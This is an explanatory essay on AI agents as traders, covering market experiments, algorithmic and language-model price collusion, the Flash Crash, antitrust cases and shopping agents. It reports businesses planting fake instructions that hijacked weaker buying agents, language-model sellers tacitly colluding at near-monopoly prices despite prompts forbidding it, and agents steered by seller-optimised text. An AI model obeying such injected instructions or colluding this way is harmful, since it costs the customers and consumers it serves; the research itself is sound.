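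Prices also stayed far from equilibrium, although earlier experiments with only people or only programs had converged reliably. Tests of either group alone may therefore not predict how markets will behave in the coming years, when people and agents will presumably trade side by side. People's beliefs about the mixture may also matter. De Luca and colleagues describe experiments by Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt in which adding simple trading programs made the market more efficient when people knew about them and less efficient when they didn't, though results varied a lot between sessions.

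Later work suggested that the programs' advantage over people was less general than it had seemed. When De Luca and colleagues released orders gradually instead of all at once, the programs were no longer clearly better. *Why Robots Failed* reports that, under some conditions, people beat programs that handled one order at a time, but they never beat programs that handled several at once.

### A market of language models

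The traders in these experiments dealt in identical units and knew exactly what each was worth to them. A shopper, by contrast, has to find out what is on offer and whether it meets their needs. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated this kind of market with language models on both sides. Assistant agents buy for customers, and service agents sell for restaurants or building contractors.

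A customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's assistant searches a directory, messages restaurants, receives proposals with prices, and pays for one. At first it doesn't know which restaurants fit, and the restaurants don't know the customer's budget. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

A purchase gives the customer a utility of V × F − P. V is the value of having the request met, which Bansal and colleagues set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price paid. If flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who wants them with live music gains $12 by paying $10 at a suitable restaurant and loses $10 by paying the same at one without live music. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all customers.

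When Bansal and colleagues gave each assistant the three best matches for its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. Welfare was lower with ordinary keyword search, but models from the large AI companies still did better than a rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignores the other requirements. Asking sellers questions therefore recovered information that wasn't in the directory, which is a modest version of what Hayek credits markets with doing.

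When assistants saw 100 search results instead of 3, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a decline with scale, but the list grew while the number of traders stayed the same. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

The order in which proposals arrived had the largest effect. Assistants accepted the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, although in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the acceptance rates were 60% and 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage. They warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from answering faster than from improving their prices or quality.

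This warning goes a little further than the experiment. In a companion test of search rankings, the three businesses were identical. If their proposals were equally good too, the customer lost nothing by getting the first one, and the agents weren't choosing speed over quality. But it is worrying that some agents never waited for a second offer, because they couldn't have known whether it was better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this habit also helps explain why long lists do harm, since an assistant that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get its first proposal from one of them.

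Sunder's analysis suggests that a platform could hold all proposals for a minute and then show them together in random order, much like collecting bids before matching them. This would make up for a weakness in the agents, as double-auction rules do for traders who bid at random. Rules about timing wouldn't prevent deception, though. Some businesses in the simulation planted fake instructions to the assistant in their descriptions, and these businesses often received all the payments from weaker models such as GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

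All these models are now more than a year old. Nobody seems to have rerun the simulation with models from late 2026, but related experiments suggest that the problem persists. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, treats the first-proposal effect as something a model must overcome before anyone can measure its preferences. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) still found a strong bias towards whichever option came first.

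The most direct comparison with the older work is *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026), which repeated classic double-auction experiments with language models in place of students. Prices approached equilibrium more slowly than with people, or not at all, and the allocations were less efficient. This is odd, because language models can explain supply and demand, yet they struggled in a market where traders making random offers did well. One possible reason is that random traders keep making offers until one succeeds, whereas a trader with a strategy can hold out too long for a better price and miss a deal that would have suited both sides. Results also differed greatly between families of models, and between buyers and sellers, so it is risky to generalise from one model to "AI traders".

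Other kinds of market give mixed results. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines systems that pair participants according to their stated rankings, as some countries do to match new doctors with hospitals. When ranking honestly was the best strategy for everyone, the system worked better for language models than it does for people, who often misunderstand the rules or try to outwit them. But the efficiency of the matches depended heavily on the exact conditions.

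Agents did badly in markets where the seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs, as in car repair. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), sellers running on GPT-5.1 regularly offered deals on which the buyer could expect to lose. In one-time trades, the market often broke down, and the agents cooperated much less successfully than people had in similar experiments. With repeated rounds, sellers cut their prices and buyers returned. But buyers looked mostly at the price and sellers got away with widespread fraud, so a low price was little evidence of a good deal.

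### Mistakes that don't cancel

Even an agent that trades well can misjudge what its principal wants. Hadfield and Koh distinguish two kinds of damage. The principal may get the wrong goods at the going price, as if she had made a mistake herself. The mistakes may also move the price so that it no longer reflects what people want, which affects everyone who relies on it.

Whether agents' mistakes move the price depends on how correlated they are, because correlated errors don't fully average out, however large the market is. If each agent's estimate of what its principal would pay is typically off by 10%, and is too high as often as too low, the average of a million estimates is typically off by about 0.01% if the errors are independent, but by about 5% if any two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.25.

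When agents overvalue a good, the effect on its price depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price changes. If agents overvalue it by 5% on average, the price rises by about 5% × d/(d + s), where d and s are the percentage changes in the amounts demanded and supplied when the price changes by 1%. If the supply is fixed, as with concert tickets, the price rises by the full 5%. If buyers and sellers respond equally, it rises by 2.5%, and sellers also produce more of the good than people really want.

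The figure of 0.25 is only an illustration, and the true correlation probably differs between markets. Copies of one model share whatever flaws the model has. Using models from several companies would help only partly, since *A Cue's Hidden Price* found that agents' reactions to sellers' marketing were partly shared across models. People make the same mistakes too, which is how fashions and housing bubbles happen. But copies of a model differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen, without the differences in upbringing, memory and mood that people have.

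A good rule can remove some of the correlation between agents' errors. If every agent sees the same list in the same order, a bias towards the first item sends them all to the same seller. If the platform shuffles the list separately for each agent, the bias is just as strong, but the errors become nearly independent and mostly cancel in a large market. Shuffling doesn't correct shared errors about the goods themselves, such as a belief that one brand is better than it is.

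Hadfield and Koh also cite a model by Dai and Koh in which buyers can benefit from a distortion. The gap between what agents choose and what people want can lower market prices, and consumers can gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the agents' mistakes. However, independent pricing programs sometimes learn to keep prices high.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of the loss within the next twenty. No news about the companies explained the fall. In September, the two federal market regulators published an account that began with an investment fund selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index (agreements to trade at a later date), worth about $4.1 billion. The fund used a program set to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume,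 whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period the high-frequency traders exchanged about 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The fund's program used high volume as a sign of plenty of buyers, which is usually correct, but this time the volume came largely from firms passing the same contracts around.

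Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues examined the records of individual accounts in a 2017 study in the *Journal of Finance*. They concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse, and that these traders had behaved much as they did on any other day. Others dispute how the crash started. The exchange that ran the futures market argued that the fund's order was normal and made up only a small part of trading. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with trying to push the price down by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. They said that he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders, but many economists doubt that one man's orders could have had such a large effect.

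The crash is only a partial precedent for a market of AI agents, because the programs involved weren't copies of one model and weren't misjudging the value of a good on somebody's behalf. But it shows how a strategy that is safe for one firm can fail when many firms use it. Buying and quickly reselling works as long as slower investors are ready to buy, and that afternoon too few of them were. Futures stopped falling when the exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave other buyers time to come in. Individual shares had no such pause, and some sold for a cent in trades that the exchanges later cancelled. Regulators approved automatic pauses for individual shares the following month.

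## Do machine sellers compete or collude?

When only a few firms sell a product, prices can stay high because the firms stop undercutting one another. Economists call this collusion if the firms keep prices up by punishing any firm that cuts its price, and tacit collusion if they do this without discussing it.

Most experiments on machine sellers use variants of one simulated market. Two firms make similar products at a cost of 1 per unit and set their prices simultaneously each period. In the competitive equilibrium, each firm charges about 1.47 and earns about 22 per period. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. Both firms therefore do better at 1.92, but if one cuts its price to 1.65, it earns about 41 and the other only about 20.

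The prospect of punishment can remove this temptation. Suppose that after the first price cut, both firms will charge 1.47 forever. A firm that cheats then gains 7 once and loses 12 in every later period. If it values next period's profit at δ times this period's, it has no reason to cheat if 34/(1 − δ) ≥ 41 + 22δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 7/19, or about 0.37. Most firms are presumably more patient than that.

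It is hard for firms to collude without talking. They have to arrive at a price, tell cheating apart from a response to lower costs, and believe that the other will retaliate if they cheat. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of laboratory experiments in which people often colluded tacitly with two sellers, rarely with three, and almost never with four or more. Some later experiments found more collusion among three or four people.

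Competition law reflects this difficulty. American law forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts look for what they have called a meeting of minds. European law similarly forbids agreements and concerted practices. A petrol station owner who matches the price across the road has agreed to nothing, so she breaks no law even if both prices stay high. Authorities are lenient about tacit collusion partly because they think people can rarely manage it. It is also difficult to remedy, because a court can order managers to stop meeting but can hardly order a firm to ignore its rival's prices.

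### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano and colleagues handed the pricing decisions to Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of scores, one for every price it could charge in every situation. There are 15 possible prices, and the two firms' prices in the previous period define the situation, so the table has 15 × 225 = 3,375 scores. After charging a price, the program updates the score for that price:

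new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on the future, which was 0.95 in the main experiment. The programs start by choosing prices at random and do so less often over time. They have no information about demand and can't send messages.

The usual measure of the outcome is Δ = (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ), where π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ the competitive profit and πᴹ the monopoly profit. Once the programs had settled, Δ averaged between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the learning settings. It was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

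High prices alone don't prove collusion, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and recorded how the other responded. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next period, and in most cases prices returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. More than 95% of the forced cuts lost money for the program that made them. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, priced almost competitively. So did programs that gave little weight to future profits. When the discount factor δ was 0.35 instead of 0.95, the profit gain Δ fell to 0.16.

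### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. The researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Because stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, they also used brand headquarters' decisions about adoption, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

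The Assad working paper of 2020 reports that profit margins rose by 9%, but only where a station had competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted the software and did not change when only one did. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should have helped monopolists and lone adopters too. The researchers saw prices but not code, so the data don't show how the programs kept margins up.

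### Language models as sellers

Q-learning programs need so much practice that few firms would let one learn on real customers, but language models come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the market for 300 periods. Each agent saw the prices from up to 100 past periods and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation.

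Fish and colleagues did 21 runs with each of two prompts. The first repeated that profit was what mattered, and agents given it earned close to monopoly profits. The second added that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, and the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The added sentence didn't give the agents new information, since agents with the first prompt said yes all 20 times they were asked whether undercutting sells more.

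In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran the first prompt, using GPT-5.2 set to reason at length instead of GPT-4. The average price was 1.79. The average profit was 27.2, still above the competitive level of 22.3 but below the monopoly level of 33.8.

### Markets with different sellers

In all these experiments, the sellers ran the same program or model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) used different combinations of the cheapest models from four companies as the sellers in a four-firm version of the market. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

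| Models running the four firms | Δ (0 = competitive profit, 1 = monopoly profit) | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
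| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

GPT's figure is negative because in most runs its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying and everyone lost, not because competition was fierce. Among the other models, Gemini held the price up and gained least. It opened at 3.00 in every run and settled at the highest price, while its partners made more money by charging a few cents less.

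Mixing models had no consistent effect. Lee reports that markets with Gemini were more collusive than expected from each model's separate behaviour, and that the market with one of each model was less collusive than expected. But with 20 runs per combination, none of these differences was statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that some differences between sellers lowered prices much more than others. Two patient agents running on DeepSeek-R1 priced 22% above the competitive level. That figure fell to 10% when one agent was told to care only about the short term, and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's past prices. It was only 2% to 8% when a language model faced a Q-learning program. Pairing a large model with a smaller one barely changed it, at 21%, because the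 smaller model followed the larger one's lead. As the number of identical sellers grew, the figure fell from 36% with three to 11% with four and 3% with five.

How a firm connects the model to the market may matter as much as the choice of model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that read the full record of both firms' prices and set a price every period still kept prices high. When agents worked from summaries of their own results and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods, prices fell to near the competitive level. In further tests, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history made the most difference. A regulator who inspected only the model and its prompt would miss these design choices.

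Evidence on markets that mix people and programs is also divided. In experiments by Werner (2025), replacing people with programs tended to raise prices when there were two firms. With three firms, programs weakened competition only if most firms used one and the people were inexperienced. By contrast, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports lower prices when people could hand pricing over to a collusive program, or override its advice, than when they set prices themselves. A theoretical reason is that even one person who defects can destabilise collusion among AI agents (Collina, 2025, *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*).

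### Punishment or too little experimenting?

The high prices have two main explanations. One is that programs learn to punish price cuts and to expect punishment for their own. The other is that they stop experimenting too early, which can keep prices high even though no program is punishing price cuts. Hadfield and Koh describe this as a learning trap, in which a program discards low prices before it has learned that undercutting would be profitable.

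The distinction matters because a trap should be easy to break. If nobody retaliates, a cleverer rival can undercut the others and take the profit, and firms will replace the programs that let this happen. High prices last longer when sellers punish undercutting.

There is good evidence that Calvano's programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. Forced cuts provoked retaliation, and prices fell when the programs couldn't punish or gave no weight to future profits. Programs that experimented more generally earned higher profits, while a learning trap would produce the opposite. But punishment can't explain the behavior of every learning program. In 2008 Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning programs without memory restricted their output even more than programs with memory, although they couldn't punish anyone. Bichler and colleagues tested UCB, a simple learning rule that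 uses only its own profits. Two copies of it were still near the highest allowed price after ten million periods. One possible reason is that identical copies try the same prices at the same time, so neither learns how much it would gain by charging less than the other.

The evidence on language models is less clear. Fish and colleagues showed that stated concerns about price wars affect prices. They returned to particular moments in old runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised prices by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about as much.

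But an agent can try to avoid a price war that its rival would never start. Fish and colleagues interpret their price data as reward and punishment, but the pattern is weak. With the prompt that produced the highest prices, an agent whose rival charged 0.10 less lowered its own price by about 0.01 in the next period. In Lee's markets, after the first 30 periods, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22% of the time, and Claude 18%. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, all the sellers kept their opening price of 3.00, and each earned less than half the competitive profit. Their notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

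Instructions about patience give conflicting results. Theory predicts that sellers who care less about the future will charge less, and Keppo's agents behaved this way. GPT-4 agents told that earlier profit is always preferable charged 1.685 on average, almost the same as the 1.689 they charged without that instruction. The GPT-4 instruction was milder than Keppo's, which may explain why the results differ.

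The two explanations may be compatible for language models. If a model has picked up from human writing the idea that price cuts lead to price wars, it will rarely cut its price, and so will rarely discover that its rival wouldn't have responded. Fish and colleagues say that nobody yet knows what in the training causes this caution. If the behavior is mostly caution, better learners should be able to exploit it, as one did in an experiment by Bichler and colleagues. A learning program that could see its rival's prices kept its own just below a language model's and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped keeping its price high and both prices fell.

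### How much should this worry anyone?

Sceptics' first objection is that the programs learn too slowly. In a typical setting, Calvano's programs took 850,000 periods to settle, which is about eight years if prices change every five minutes. A firm could train its program in advance, but when Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had trained against different rivals, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 before recovering. Bichler and colleagues found that most standard learning programs eventually reach competitive prices, though often only after hundreds of thousands of periods. Language models have largely removed the objection about speed because they reach high prices within 300 periods and often much sooner.

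A stronger objection is that these markets are too simple. Costs don't change, the same few firms stay in business, and an equation represents the buyers, so they can't search harder when prices rise. When Calvano and colleagues let one firm enter and leave at random, Δ fell below 0.60 and cheating was often profitable.

Sceptics also doubt that sellers with different software could coordinate. Keppo's results support this doubt when the programs learn in different ways or see different data, but Lee's results offer it little support when the sellers simply buy language models from different companies. The best evidence against the sceptics comes from the German petrol stations, where costs, rivals and customers were all real, although that study covers software from before language models.

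### Programs that read each other's code

In all these experiments, sellers can punish one another only if they will meet again. Programs may be able to collude even if they meet only once, because one program can show another exactly how it will decide. Suppose the two firms set prices once, and each can charge either 1.92 or 1.47. The table gives a firm's profit.

| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
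|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.92 | 34 | 12 |
| Firm charges 1.47 | 37 | 22 |

A firm earns more by charging 1.47 whatever its rival does, so both charge 1.47 and earn 22 each. They would each earn 34 if both charged 1.92. This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which charging 1.92 is cooperating and charging 1.47 is defecting.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. Suppose both firms submit the program "cooperate if your code equals mine, otherwise defect". Each then earns 34. A firm that submits anything else will face a rival charging 1.47 and can earn at most 22. Neither firm gains by switching, so cooperation is stable even though the firms will never meet again. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

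The trick is fragile because it depends on an exact text match. One extra space makes two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. The firms must also have chosen the same text beforehand, which is about as hard without communication as choosing the same price. Both firms submitting "always defect" is also an equilibrium.

Later work made cooperation depend on what the other program does instead of how its author wrote it. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate with them. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs will find the proof despite the apparent circularity, even if their code is different. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler method in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing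 against it and copies its choice. The chance of cooperating outright keeps the two programs from simulating each other for ever. With ε = 0.05, a firm that always charges 1.47 against this program earns 0.05 × 37 + 0.95 × 22 = 22.75 on average, far less than the 34 it would earn if both cooperated.

Game theorists usually assume that players can't inspect one another's strategies before they act. Bruno Salcedo argued in 2015 that pricing programs would inevitably end up colluding if each could periodically decode the others. Calvano and colleagues question how often this would apply, because the rival programs must stay unchanged in the meantime. Researchers are also still far from being able to prove how a language model will behave. It is more feasible for a firm to simulate a rival that uses the same model, but the firm would still need the rival's prompt and some assurance that the rival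 was using it.

Firms that publish their code might also make a prosecutor's work easier. Fish and colleagues quote the law firm Winston & Strawn, which advised clients in 2023 not to disclose information about their pricing algorithms because regulators could treat disclosure as communication with competitors.

### Courts and regulators

The main American cases concern firms that share a software supplier rather than programs that learned to collude by themselves. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, the reasoning behind these cases is that pricing tools make it easier for cartel members to notice when one of them cheats.

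In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, originally from Rainmaker. The guests who sued had already dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with one another. The judges held that competitors don't restrain trade merely by separately licensing the same software.

The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, in 2024 for using confidential data from competing landlords. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using such data to recommend current rents, and to train its models only on data at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the theory behind the case. New York banned software that coordinates rents among landlords in late 2025, and California extended its competition law to cover pricing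 algorithms that competitors share, starting in January 2026.

None of this clearly covers two sellers whose language models raise prices without any contact. Both owners may have acted in good faith. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, the answer was no. In *New Technologies, Old Assumptions*, Fisher (2026) argues that courts should be more willing to recognise tacit agreements. He works for the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stricter enforcement. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the Justice Department, told lawyers in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", but he was describing what a company's compliance programme should achieve, not whether its prices are illegal.

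It is also unclear whether telling models not to collude would work. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responds to such instructions. But Lee cites an experiment with three models, including GPT-5-mini, in which prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, while outside enforcement did.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it, which they could never do with a manager. An investigator could force a price cut and look for retaliation. This test would probably expose the Q-learning programs. Lee's Claude and Gemini sellers would often pass, even though they charge close to the monopoly price or more, because they rarely respond to a cut once prices have settled.

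## Whose interests are served when an agent buys and bargains for a person?

A firm that lets a program set its prices can check its profits at the end of the month, but a person who lets an agent shop for her has no such figure. She cares about how well the goods suit her, and she never sees most of what the agent passed over.

Consumer theory assumes that the person who chooses a product is also the one who benefits from it, which is why economists can infer her welfare from her purchases. When an agent chooses for her, the purchase shows only what the agent ranked highest. Suppose one coffee machine costs $80 and is worth $120 to her, while another costs $75 and is worth $100. She would gain $40 from the first and $25 from the second. If her agent buys the second, she is $15 worse off than if it had bought the first, but an economist who sees only the receipt will conclude that she preferred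 the second.

She may still be right to use the agent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that people use an agent because it chooses better than they would, or because it chooses about as well, or even a little worse, with far less effort. If comparing coffee machines would take an hour that she values at $20, delegating leaves her $5 better off despite the agent's $15 mistake. But she can't easily tell a $15 mistake from a $50 one.

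### Where the gap comes from

One reason an agent may not serve a person's interests is that its instructions are incomplete. Shahidi and colleagues note that people can't fully state what they want, and that an agent may misread what they do state. Both problems grow with the number of things a person cares about. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price soon, while someone buying one also cares about the commute, the schools, the size and the neighbourhood. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect the number of things a person cares about to strongly predict whether they use an agent. They also expect agents to catch on first in markets such as housing and job search, where the stakes are high and comparing options takes a lot of work. These predictions conflict for house buyers, because their many preferences make an agent harder to instruct, while the high stakes and the work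 of comparing houses make one more useful.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents knew the preferences of the people they traded for. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude, the company's AI model, what they liked to read. Agents then traded the books for them. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but random guessing would agree on 50%. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the participants.

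When an agent has few instructions, its choices depend more on the model's habits. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to observe those habits. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, and the agent had to buy one for "a typical person" with no stated requirements. The researchers randomized the positions, prices, ratings and badges to isolate the effect of each. The table shows how such changes affected a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

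| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The badge could let a seller nearly double a product's price without losing customers, according to the statistical model that Allouah and colleagues fitted to Claude Sonnet 4's choices. In that model, the badge adds 1.060 to a product's score, and the price enters as −1.623 × ln(price). A product that gains the badge therefore keeps the same score if its price is multiplied by e^(1.060/1.623), or about 1.92. A $20 stapler could then sell for about $38.

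An agent has some reason to trust a shop's recommendation, since a real badge may reflect real quality, but it has less reason to choose a product for its position on the page. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product when it appeared in the middle of the top row as when it appeared in the bottom right corner. Telling agents to ignore position barely helped. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top, and sales moved between products although customers' wants hadn't changed.

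The agents also missed some easy choices. When eight products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it about 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. Such errors would do a customer little harm, and they had become rarer with each generation of models, so the rates are probably out of date. The study also had no human comparison group and no actual customer whose wishes the agent could get wrong, so it shows how models choose when nobody has given them any preferences to follow.

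Sellers can exploit these habits to win sales without giving the customer any benefit, such as a lower price. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. The new text had no detectable effect in three quarters of the tests, but it made a large difference in the rest, raising one phone case's share of sales by 23.6 percentage points.

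The company that provides the agent has interests too. Shahidi and colleagues describe several ways providers might charge for agents, including subscriptions. Agents might also be free and funded by advertising, as search engines are. The provider would then earn money from the sellers that the agent is supposed to choose between. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025), the legal scholar Christina Lee argues that agency law, which governs people who act for others, has no adequate tools to deal with "shadow principals" behind an AI agent. There is little public evidence on how far providers steer purchases. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* discusses a related case, coding agents that favour their own maker's models.

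Even a provider with no such interest may have trained its agent for a different job. A chatbot usually helps the person it is talking to, but an agent that phones a company to dispute a bill has to protect its principal's interests against the company's representative. Companies already sell agents that do this. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that developers have largely neglected this role when training and testing agents.

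### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic let agents trade real belongings on behalf of 69 employees in San Francisco, according to the company's *Project Deal* (2026). The employees volunteered and received $100 each. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted offers and haggled in the company's chat system for a week without consulting anyone.

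Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of running on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one version, an all-Opus one, counted. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods. One employee's agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

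In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Comparing sales of the same item across all four markets, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The estimates may be slightly too high, because Opus agents may also have been better at finding good trading partners.

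The two price effects almost cancel. If buyer and seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, the estimates imply that the price rises by only 23 cents. Much of what one person gains on price by using a better model is therefore the other person's loss, and people could end up paying for better models just to avoid a disadvantage. The extra deals are more likely to be a real gain, although some may have left others without an item they wanted.

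Participants hardly seemed to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, without knowing which model was which. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. That is plausible, but a sample of 28 is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. Some people may also have cared more about which items they got than about two or three dollars. Even so, bad agents normally lose business because customers notice and leave, and these results suggest that this check would be weak.

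Instructions about bargaining style had little effect. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less.

Participants in this pilot worked for Anthropic, which made the agents, had chosen to take part, and were trading with colleagues, so they had little reason to cheat. They also chose their own bargaining style, so the comparison between aggressive and friendly instructions wasn't a randomised test. Anthropic partly addressed this in Project Swap by rerunning each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it charges more for its stronger models, but academic work is consistent with it. Stanford HAI's *The Art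 of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study by Zhu and colleagues in which agents' negotiating skills varied widely.

### Do people's differences disappear?

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for buying and selling agents, and compared the agents' deals with those that people negotiated themselves. The agents' results were at least as spread out as the people's, although one might expect using the same model to make deals more similar, because a shy person's agent would bargain as well as a confident person's.

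*Agentic Interactions* also reports that when agents were matched with different counterparties, results depended on who had written an agent's instructions as much as on the information or code that agents shared, and often more. The abstract, reprinted in part by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Agentic interactions* (2025), uses the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent well and reports that it varies with the principal's personal characteristics. When people delegate bargaining to agents, the advantage may therefore shift from those who haggle well to those who write good instructions.

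This seems to conflict with Project Deal, as Anthropic acknowledges. One likely reason is that Anthropic's participants didn't have to write their own instructions. Claude interviewed them all about the same subjects, which probably helped people who would otherwise have left out something important. Anthropic also tested only how aggressive the instructions were, which is a small part of instructing an agent well. If the interviews help explain the difference, a good interview could reduce the inequality that Imas and colleagues found.

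### Sending a tougher bargainer

In the 1950s Thomas Schelling argued that a principal can get a better deal by sending an agent who is less willing to settle than the principal is. The other side must then accept a worse price or lose the deal. Such an agent differs from the ideal discussed so far, which is one that wants exactly what its principal wants.

Suppose a buyer values a used bicycle at $100 and the seller would accept as little as $40. Each gives an agent a price limit, and the agents settle halfway between the two limits. The buyer and seller can each state their true limit or a tougher one.

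| | Seller's agent accepts $40 or more | Seller's agent accepts $85 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent pays up to $100 | Price $70: each gains $30 | Price $92.50: buyer gains $7.50, seller $52.50 |
| Buyer's agent pays up to $55 | Price $47.50: buyer gains $52.50, seller $7.50 | No deal: both gain nothing |

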